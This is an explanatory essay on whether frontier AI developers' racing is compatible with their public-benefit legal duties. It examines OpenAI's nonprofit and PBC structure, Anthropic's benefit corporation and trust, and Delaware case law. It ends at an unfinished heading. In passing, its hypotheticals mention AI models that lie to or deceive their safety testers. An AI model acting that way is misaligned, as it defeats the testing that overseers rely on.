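# Whether racing to build advanced AI is consistent with public-benefit obligations

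## What is racing, and which AI developers owe the public a duty?

Racing means developing artificial intelligence (AI) at a pace set by the wish not to be overtaken. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, can do this. They train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and they include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). Most large companies answer to their investors and to the general law. OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken on public-benefit obligations, which are legal duties to serve the public. A charity controls OpenAI, and both firms operate through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit, a stated public purpose, and the people its conduct affects.

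The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had doubts about leaving AI to commercial rivalry. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in an email to Musk that a for-profit company such as Google should not develop powerful AI. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), an essay on corporate form, cites that email alongside a 2017 interview in which Altman said he wanted OpenAI to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he and his co-founders have wrestled since the company's beginning with the choice between not building AI, which would forgo its benefits, and building it too fast, which he calls reckless.

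Yet both companies are now among those setting the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a hostile reply to Amodei's essay, describes a few companies "in an outright race" for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in the lead. Amodei is more positive about commercial success, which he thinks can help a careful company push the others to compete on safety. But he also thinks that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that developers, including his own company, must slow down.

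### Competing, racing and dropping precautions

People use the word "race" for conduct that varies a good deal, and an invented developer, Larkspur, may help to pull it apart.

Competing at the frontier just means trying to build and sell very good models while other developers do the same. For example, a developer called Larkspur finishes a model in April, spends ten weeks on the safety tests in its plan, and releases the model in the summer. Larkspur hopes to win customers from a rival, but the rival did not influence the release date.

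A developer is racing when it changes its plans because of a rival. Suppose a developer called Larkspur hears in January that a rival will release a model in March. Its researchers had planned to spend the spring finding out why their last model sometimes lied to testers, but Larkspur starts its next training run immediately instead. Larkspur is racing even though it still carries out every planned test.

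A developer goes further when it drops precautions because of rivals. The rival releases its model on a Monday, when Larkspur still needs two weeks to finish checking whether its own model helps people make biological weapons. Larkspur releases its model that Wednesday, before the check is finished.

The law may well treat these differently. A company that exists to develop AI for the public's benefit will have trouble doing so without competing. If it releases a model with a test unfinished, a court or regulator can examine a specific safeguard that the company had planned but skipped because of another company's schedule. The January decision is harder to judge. Larkspur broke no rule of its own, and the research it gave up might or might not have found something important. From outside, the decision also looks much like ordinary competition, since only the reason for the date makes it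 racing.

Racing can also be hard to distinguish from dropping precautions. Amodei argues for slowing down so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up with what the models can do. If he is right, time is itself a precaution, and a developer that gives it up to keep pace with a rival has dropped a precaution, even if it completes every safety check.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build the next generation of AI. A company in that position lets others set its pace, at least in part. That makes it a racer in the sense used here,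 but doesn't show that it has dropped any safeguard. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a report for the Associated Press, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wondered whether American developers would "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as they lose ground to Chinese models that answer almost anything.

### Nonprofits, corporations and the form in between

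Latsonas explains the legal forms through a friend who cycles the length of Japan. If she rides to save a library, she is roughly like a nonprofit, because the money people give her is for the library and she may take out only the costs of the trip. A nonprofit can earn a great deal of money, but it has no owners to pay, and the law commits its assets to its charitable purpose. Donors and the people it is meant to help generally cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Enforcement falls mostly to the attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer.

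If investors fund an AI developer and keep its profits, it is an ordinary corporation. Its directors have wide latitude in how they pursue profit and may spend heavily on safety if they judge that it helps the business, but nobody can require them to put the public first.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) has made commitments to both the public and its investors. It has stockholders and can pay them dividends, so it is not a charity, though the name misleads people. California law adds to the confusion by also using the term for a kind of nonprofit. Delaware law, which governs most of the companies in question, requires a PBC's directors to balance the competing interests, but the state's courts have not yet defined a proper balance. Few PBCs have publicly traded shares. Ortutay lists the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller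 than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Whatever the form, the directors owe a fiduciary duty, which legally requires people who manage something for others to act with loyalty and care. Loyalty means not serving oneself at the expense of the organisation or its purpose. Care includes finding out the relevant facts before deciding. Courts can be strict about loyalty. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, the New York case from which Latsonas takes the essay's title, two men had developed a property together. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered one of them a better deal, which the man took without telling his partner. The court held that he had breached his duty.

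Legal forms differ in whom directors must be loyal to, and that difference can decide very large questions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing him would have breached the directors' duty to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. If Twitter had been a PBC, the law could have required its directors to consider more than the price.

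### Who owes what

The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. This structure dates from the October 2025 recapitalization, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it described the nonprofit as giving up 74% of its control.

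The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. This wording comes from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state chose not to object to the recapitalization. The Group's directors must balance the usual interests, except on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission. This rule is in the Group's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state.

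Anthropic has no parent charity. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, describes a single Delaware PBC and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally has the power to elect a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake. That majority is four of the seven directors. Ortutay reports that electing the fourth also requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

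The other large American developers have no comparable duty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, lists Meta and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, simply as for-profit companies. Meta (2026) still spoke of "personal superintelligence for everyone" in its third-quarter results, where it announced its first frontier model. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) shows that companies belonging to Mark Zuckerberg and his wife hold about 56% of the votes, so he largely decides how far Meta pursues that goal for the public's sake.

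xAI's status has moved about the most. By the Future of Life Institute's account, it started in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of the form) a month later, and gave that status up in May 2024. It was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation a year afterwards. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Nevada filings that Newser cites. NDTV's *The Sale Of xAI Comes With Tax, Financial And Legal Benefits* has SpaceX at first keeping it as a wholly owned subsidiary. Then in May Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and continue as SpaceXAI, the name for SpaceX's AI products, as Xinhua reported in *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). Whichever legal shell now holds the work, its owner is a Texas corporation with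 shares on the Nasdaq exchange, as SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) records.

| Developer | Legal form | What the directors must serve | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Delaware nonprofit | The mission and the public it is meant to benefit | California Attorney General |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware PBC under the Foundation's control | A balance of stockholders, people affected and the mission; only the mission on safety and security | California Attorney General; OpenAI |
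| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq | A balance of stockholders, people affected and the stated public benefit | Anthropic |
| Google (with Google DeepMind) | For-profit corporation | The company and its stockholders | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | For-profit corporation, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | The company and its stockholders | Meta; Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation; no benefit status since May 2024 | SpaceX and its stockholders | SpaceX; Future of Life Institute |

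### The wording of the missions

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Foundation and the Group share this mission, and the agreement with California keeps the wording that was in the nonprofit's certificate in October 2025. Fortune counted six changes to the mission statement across nine of OpenAI's annual tax filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. Those filings describe the nonprofit's mission to the tax authority, but the certificate sets its charitable purpose.

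Anthropic's wording has changed once. Willison (2026), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes certificates that another researcher obtained from Delaware. The 2021 text commits Anthropic to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", with the aim of "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions keep the opening but change the aim to "the long term benefit of humanity". The change is small, and Willison found it much less interesting than OpenAI's revisions. Still, the new wording slightly strengthens the case for patience, since a developer in a hurry could have cited "technological improvement" as something that speed delivers.

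The two missions differ more from each other than either does from its earlier version, though neither mentions speed or rivals. OpenAI's describes an outcome, which could come about even if another organisation built AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticises the restructuring, argues that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that building it is not the mission. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expressed a similar view in 2019, when he told a podcast that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark cited in Frazier (2025), *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*. Anthropic's mission describes an activity, developing advanced AI. This makes it easier for the company to explain why it must stay at the frontier, though the mission also commits it to developing AI "responsibly".

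### Duties, commitments and promises

Developers have made many statements about the public good, but only some are legally binding. The firmest duties come from a developer's legal form and certificate of incorporation, and a company cannot drop them by editing its website. One example is the Foundation's duty to its charitable purpose.

Other commitments bind because the company made them to a state, or because a statute attaches consequences to them. OpenAI's agreement with California, for example, ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under it. Statutes can also give force to a company's own policies. Not For Private Gain (2026), a later review by the same critics, compares two sets of OpenAI's published safety rules. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and faces penalties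 if it does not follow the framework. In the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI goes further and commits to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain dangerous fields. The critics could not find that commitment in the newer document. If they have read both documents correctly, the penalties may not apply to the rule that would most restrain a racing developer.

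Other promises are only morally binding. Google's prospectus for its 2004 initial public offering prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which, as Ortutay notes, had no legal force. Even a promise worded like a legal obligation may belong in this group. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles on its website, declares that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty so broad could constrain anyone. Such promises may still matter in court. Frazier points out that judges in California and Delaware can consider outside evidence in disputes over whether an organisation has kept to its founding documents, so a remark on a podcast might help to settle what a mission means.

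### From OpenAI's founding to Anthropic's listing

- **December 2015:** Altman, Musk and several others found OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit controls it, and investors' returns have a ceiling.
- **2021:** Anthropic files its first certificate of incorporation, with a public benefit written into it.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI (2024) publishes its board's case for a new corporate structure.
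- **May 2025:** OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control under whatever structure follows.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes the recapitalization, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The ceiling on investors' returns goes.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares on Nasdaq. The listing was set to make it the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

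## What does charity law require of a nonprofit that controls an AI developer?

A charity's certificate of incorporation states a purpose and ties the charity's property to it. OpenAI filed its first certificate in Delaware in December 2015 and included a copy in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's registry of charities. Under the certificate, the nonprofit would fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology for the public's benefit, and would seek to make it open source "when applicable". The certificate irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to these purposes. If OpenAI shut down, any property left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to a government.

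The certificate also bars private gain, which means the charity can't hand its income or assets to insiders. It may still pay its engineers well, buy computers from companies that profit from the sale, and own a business, as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, cites Mozilla in defence of OpenAI's own for-profit arm. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), three scholars of nonprofit law, add that the nonprofit's board must keep overseeing such an arm after creating it.

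Like other directors, charity directors owe duties of loyalty and care, but they owe them to the charity's purpose. Cal State LA, a public university, tells nonprofit trustees that a nonprofit's best interests are its charitable purposes. Suppose a director of the OpenAI Foundation votes to speed up a release because OpenAI needs the revenue. The director must believe that the revenue will help the mission and, before voting, should find out what safety work the faster schedule would cut.

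Some lawyers recognise a third duty, obedience, which requires directors to pursue the purpose in the certificate rather than some other good cause. Others see no need for it, because loyalty to a charity already means loyalty to its purpose. The difference would matter if OpenAI's directors decided, honestly and after long study, to spend everything on cancer research. They would have abandoned the purpose without enriching themselves or being careless, and under a duty of obedience that alone would be a breach. Barrett, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, cites a related 1985 complaint by the scholar James Fishman that general corporate standards don't account for the public purposes of nonprofits or the weakness of the controls on them.

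### Oberly v. Kirby

A family quarrel forced Delaware's highest court to choose between corporate and trust standards. F.M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931, and by the 1980s his grandson Fred controlled it. Fred secretly made his wife and four children members, which let them elect the foundation's directors, and in 1986 they voted his brother and two sisters off the board.

The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them. The attorney general also challenged a deal from the year before, in which the foundation had swapped its shares in Alleghany for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred chaired Alleghany, and all four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock.

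In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the attorney general wanted the Supreme Court of Delaware to apply trust law, under which trustees can almost never make deals in which they have a personal interest. The judges instead applied the more flexible rules of corporate law, because Kirby could have set up a trust but had chosen a corporation, and they thought his choice deserved respect. The deal could therefore stand if independent directors approved it, or if the directors proved to a court that it was fair. The judges found it fair because the foundation was under pressure from a tax rule to sell, and Alleghany paid the market price when any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount. Fred kept control of the foundation, even though he had ignored for eleven years a rule that it have at least three members.

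The judges still distinguished the foundation from an ordinary company, holding that people who run a charity have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets. A charity has no power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, even if directors with no personal stake approve it. Courts can also remove a faithless director.

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware charity, so its directors can expect similar treatment. Charities have a close equivalent of the business judgment rule, under which courts leave informed, disinterested and honest decisions alone. Judges will not overrule a decision about pace just because they would have made a different one. The special duty sets an outer limit, but *Oberly* offers no example of a threat that crosses it, because the court found none. The wording suggests an identifiable danger. If Larkspur were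 a charity, it would have more trouble defending a decision to release a model halfway through a biological weapons check than a decision to start a training run in January.

Directors may face more difficulty if they own shares themselves. In *Oberly*, owning stock in Alleghany was enough to give the foundation's directors a conflict of interest, so they had to prove that the deal was fair. A Foundation director who owned shares in OpenAI Group would probably have the same conflict in a deal between the Foundation and the Group. A vote to speed up development might also raise the value of those shares, but it is less clear that a court would treat it the same way.

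### When a gift creates a trust

Trust law can still apply to a particular gift. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in northern California, set out the state's test in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A charitable trust requires a donor who intends to create one, property, and a charitable purpose. Someone who leaves money to a hospital for its general purposes makes an ordinary gift, but if the money is for medical research, the hospital holds it in trust and must spend it on that research.

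Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI called this an ordinary gift. Musk said he gave it on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. In September 2017 he told his co-founders to commit firmly to staying or "go do something on your own", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

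In March 2025 the judge called it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), and thought the emails suggestive but not enough by themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that she had strongly indicated she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's business from escaping the nonprofit's control if a trust existed.

In January 2026 the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI left for trial the question of whether his donations had created a charitable trust. But she rejected the argument that a donor must add conditions beyond the charity's existing mission to create one. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though the hospital already does that research. The court dismissed the case in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et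 al*. The dismissal left open whether a trust existed.

A founding announcement or an email cannot create a trust by itself because it transfers no property, though it may help prove what a donor intended. A certificate of incorporation has more legal force. In the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations argued that a charitable trust covered everything the nonprofit owned. *Oberly* points to a looser arrangement, in which donors give outright to a charitable corporation for its corporate purposes. The assets must serve the charitable purpose either way, but trust law holds the people in charge to a stricter standard.

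Neither term Musk alleged concerns speed. A donor who cared about speed could give money on the condition that, for example, OpenAI release no model until outside testers had finished evaluating it.

### Must the charity build AGI first?

In April 2020, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation to make its purpose ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This could mean that the charity succeeds if AGI goes well for everyone, whoever builds it. The purpose could also be read as authorising OpenAI to build AGI itself, and perhaps as meaning that it should.

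Some evidence supports reading the mission as one of building AGI. The 2015 certificate described funding research and development. According to Fortune, OpenAI's tax filing for 2021 gave the mission as to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity". In a single 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers described the mission first as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity and later as building AGI that does. "Ensure" also sets a demanding standard, and an organisation with no advanced models of its own may have too little influence over how AGI turns out to meet it. However, while OpenAI's Charter calls for being at the cutting edge, it also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it.

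A Delaware court might disregard much of this. In *Oberly*, the siblings relied on a 1966 letter in which their father hoped that later generations of the family would manage the foundation. The judges gave the letter no legal weight because the foundation's certificate was clear without it. Not For Private Gain notes that California courts admit outside evidence more readily, whenever the words can reasonably have the meaning it supports. But the nonprofit's current certificate makes a result the goal and research and development the means, so the outcome reading fits it better.

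The certificate still leaves unclear whether the charity fails if nobody ever builds AGI. The old operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes, described the mission as ensuring that safe AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity". That wording requires AGI to exist. The certificate leaves more room for directors who think that no AGI would be better than a dangerous one.

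On the outcome reading, the charity has no duty to build AGI first. It may try to if its directors reasonably believe that doing so makes a good outcome more likely. It could also slow down or help another developer and still serve its purpose.

The Foundation's purpose could even forbid OpenAI from building AGI first. If the directors knew that a careful rival would finish a safe AGI within months, and that OpenAI could get there sooner only by releasing a model that deceives its testers, winning would threaten the result the charity exists to bring about. The attorney general would then have a strong argument under *Oberly*.

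Real directors will rarely know so much. They might suspect that the rival is less careful than it looks, or that it would keep the benefits for its owners, in which case standing aside could be the greater failure. Judges would be reluctant to settle that question. But the duty of care requires directors to inquire, and judges could more easily check whether they had. A board would be in a weak position if it assumed that being first was its mission and never asked whether being first would help.

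### The dispute over leaving the nonprofit form

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In return, the nonprofit would have held shares in a new public benefit corporation and funded charitable work in health care, education and science. In April 2025, more than thirty people and organisations asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The signatories of their letter, *Not For Private Gain*, included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several former OpenAI employees.

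The signatories argued that the nonprofit form put the mission above everything else. The nonprofit's directors had to serve the public even if OpenAI never made a profit, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have to consider stockholders' returns, and would owe the public no duty that the public could enforce. The signatories thought that no price could make up for this. They compared the change to a charity for safe nuclear development selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

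OpenAI had defended the plan largely by pointing out that its rivals could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. The signatories answered that the founders had accepted such disadvantages when they chose a nonprofit. Staying at the cutting edge helps the mission only indirectly, and only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI in front. They doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power. They thought the best reason to prefer OpenAI was its legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. If OpenAI feared that China would build advanced AI first, they argued, it could offer its staff and computers to another American developer.

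OpenAI wrote to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. The letter responds to the coalition's petition, not the *Not For Private Gain* letter, but it discusses many of the same issues.

OpenAI's lawyers attribute its changes of structure mainly to its need for capital. GPT-3, a model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and donations could never have paid for that. They write that if OpenAI had not obtained more money and talent, far richer companies with no commitment to safe and beneficial AI would have overtaken it. By 2025 Meta was planning to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in a year, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and others had made their money conditional on changing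 it. The lawyers warn that if OpenAI could not compete, AGI might end up in the hands of a few people and companies that do not focus on the public interest.

This reply is partly convincing about the charity's assets. The lawyers say that the nonprofit received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for what it transferred to the for-profit arm in 2019, and that it would exchange its stake in that arm for shares in the PBC. They also defend employees' stakes as necessary to attract people who could develop safe AGI. But according to the January 2026 order, OpenAI moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, and set the ceiling on investors' returns above $250 billion. Even if the price was fair, the charity's influence over AGI after the transfer depended on its control of the company.

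The reply is weaker on pace. It amounts to a defence of racing, since it treats being overtaken as a threat to the mission. Being overtaken threatens the mission only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than whoever overtook it. The lawyers compare OpenAI with xAI, Meta and Google but leave out Anthropic, whose own certificate of incorporation states a public benefit. Losing to Anthropic might also be bad for the mission, but OpenAI would need a different argument to show it.

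In their letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers say the lack of conventional shares put investors off. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a critical commentary, misreads the letter as an admission that nonprofit oversight had deterred them. The *Not For Private Gain* signatories had already distinguished nonprofit control from financial structure in April, when they asked why OpenAI needed to end nonprofit control to simplify its finances. The recapitalization supports the distinction, because OpenAI removed the ceiling on returns and kept the nonprofit in control.

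The critics, however, thought control was not enough and wanted the PBC's certificate to put the mission first in every decision. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, whereas a PBC's directors ordinarily have to balance the two. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, warned that even directors chosen by the nonprofit could put profit first. The nonprofit could fire them, but as Not for Private Gain pointed out, their replacements would owe the same duties and might make the same choice.

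OpenAI Group's directors must disregard stockholders' returns only on safety and security issues. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the final arrangement "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. The Foundation's own directors may not weigh stockholders' returns against the mission on any issue. If they concluded that the Group's pace posed a clear threat to the mission, their special duty under *Oberly* would give them strong reason to use their power to replace the Group's board.

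## What does a public benefit corporation owe the public?

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors have to consider investors' interests, unlike the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware introduced the form in 2013 for founders who wanted to raise money from investors without promising to put them first. Three years earlier, a Delaware court had ruled in eBay v. Newmark that directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation could not adopt a policy that openly sought not to maximize the company's value for its stockholders.

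### *eBay v. Newmark*

In 2004 the auction company eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster held the rest and ran the site almost as a community service. Most advertisements were free, and the two men had little interest in earning more. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, they adopted a poison pill, a plan that would dilute eBay's stake if the company bought more shares and make the stake hard to sell to any one buyer. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture from eBay, even after their deaths.

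Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, struck down the plan in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Chancellor William Chandler held that directors who choose a for-profit company must act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". Newmark and Buckmaster could run a generous site if they thought it was good for business, but they could not use the company's powers against a stockholder to defend a policy that openly put profit aside.

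Chandler looked closely at the craigslist plan because it was a defence against a stockholder, whereas courts rarely question a decision about when to release a product. A director of an ordinary corporation who wants ten more weeks of safety tests can usually argue that accidents lose customers, but the directors could face a legal challenge if they admit that the delay will never benefit stockholders financially. A PBC's directors can say openly that a delay will cost stockholders money and that the public benefit is worth it.

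### What Delaware's statute requires

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit can be almost anything that does good or reduces harm to people or interests other than the stockholders. Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. For an AI developer, the people affected could include its users, workers whose jobs its models take over, and anyone a criminal might harm with a model's help.

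The statute does not rank these interests or explain how to balance them. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in their critical study *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or only a fifth. Another board could give it most of the weight. OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to disregard profit on safety and security issues, but the statute does not. Anthropic's directors have no such instruction, so they decide how much weight to give safety.

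Suppose Larkspur is a public benefit corporation. Its directors could start the next training run immediately, because a late model would lose customers, or they could do the safety research first. Either decision could be lawful. But the directors can't balance interests without finding out how the decision would affect each one, so a board that looked only at the sales forecast would not have balanced them.

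Courts have not narrowed this discretion. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter reported finding no guidance on balancing in Delaware's case law. They cite practising lawyers who observed in 2022 that thousands of decisions guide ordinary corporations but none dealt specifically with PBCs. If directors are sued, the statute protects those who were informed and disinterested unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision.

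Members of the public cannot insist on a particular balance either. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to someone just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. They owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Someone injured by a hurried release might have an ordinary negligence claim, but could not sue the directors for giving safety too little weight.

Section 366 also requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, of how it has promoted the stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual results measured by those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outsider to check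 it, unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

The report is due only every two years, which is a long time in AI, but it could make a board's intentions harder to abandon. If Larkspur's directors adopted a standard that no model be released before its tests are complete, they would have to tell stockholders about the model Larkspur released with its biological weapons check unfinished. If they adopted no standard on testing or pace, the report might never mention either.

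### What "responsibly develop and maintain" means for pace

In Anthropic's stated public benefit, "responsibly" describes how the company should develop AI, including how fast. A driver with excellent brakes can still be irresponsible by driving too fast. The word can therefore limit the company's pace, but it doesn't specify one, and the law leaves that choice to the directors.

Dropping precautions is harder to defend as "responsible" than racing is. Directors would struggle to call a release responsible if they had cut short a safety check to match a rival's release date. They could more easily defend an early training run, for example by arguing that the company needs a strong model to study the dangers of strong models. However, a board that continued at full speed after Amodei's call to slow down would need to explain why it disagreed with its chief executive, or why Anthropic could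 not slow down alone.

"Develop" implies that Anthropic builds AI. If the directors decided that nobody should build it and turned the company into a publisher of books about the dangers, they would be abandoning the stated benefit and would probably have to change the certificate first. But Anthropic could pause training larger models for a year to study why its models deceive people, and reasonably call that work part of responsible development. It would also be maintaining its existing models, which the stated benefit includes.

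The certificate's wording also does not require Anthropic to be first, because "advanced" does not mean "most advanced". Anthropic may well believe it has to be at the frontier to do much good, but that is a strategic judgment, which the directors could change without amending the certificate.

Even knowing what the stated benefit requires would not settle what the company must do. If the directors were convinced that responsible development meant waiting a year, they would still have to weigh the delay against the stockholders' losses. They could decide to wait six months, or not to wait at all.

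### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Because the directors have so much discretion, it matters who chooses them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who advised Anthropic, presents the trust as the company's main addition to the PBC form. Anthropic's own *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

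Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as a child whose parents left her a house, can sue a trustee who neglects them. A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Anthropic gave this role to itself and to groups of large, long-standing stockholders. Stockholders might sue trustees who damaged the business, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but dangerous strategy.

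The trustees do not have to put safety first either. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust's purposes match the three interests that the PBC's directors must balance. Trustees could always favour profit if they thought that was right.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the trust with its four board seats but gave the co-founders new voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of shares:

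| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, with 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of three directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
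| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Election and removal of four directors |

A hedge fund that wanted Anthropic to move faster could not vote out the board, however many shares it bought. The trust's share has no end date. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders' special share ends only after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining in the company that holds it. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use that share, its votes follow those of the other stockholders.

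The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes these rules from the final prospectus, which showed four trustees and one vacancy. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

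Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Those who left include Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Bernanke and his colleagues may be very good at spotting weak or dishonest directors, but they would have to recognise a dangerous pace of development before they could replace directors for allowing it.

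An empty board seat can matter too. In early October, before the listing, the trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out that the chief executive would break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted for a slower pace and the other three against, Amodei would have decided.

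### How the trust could end

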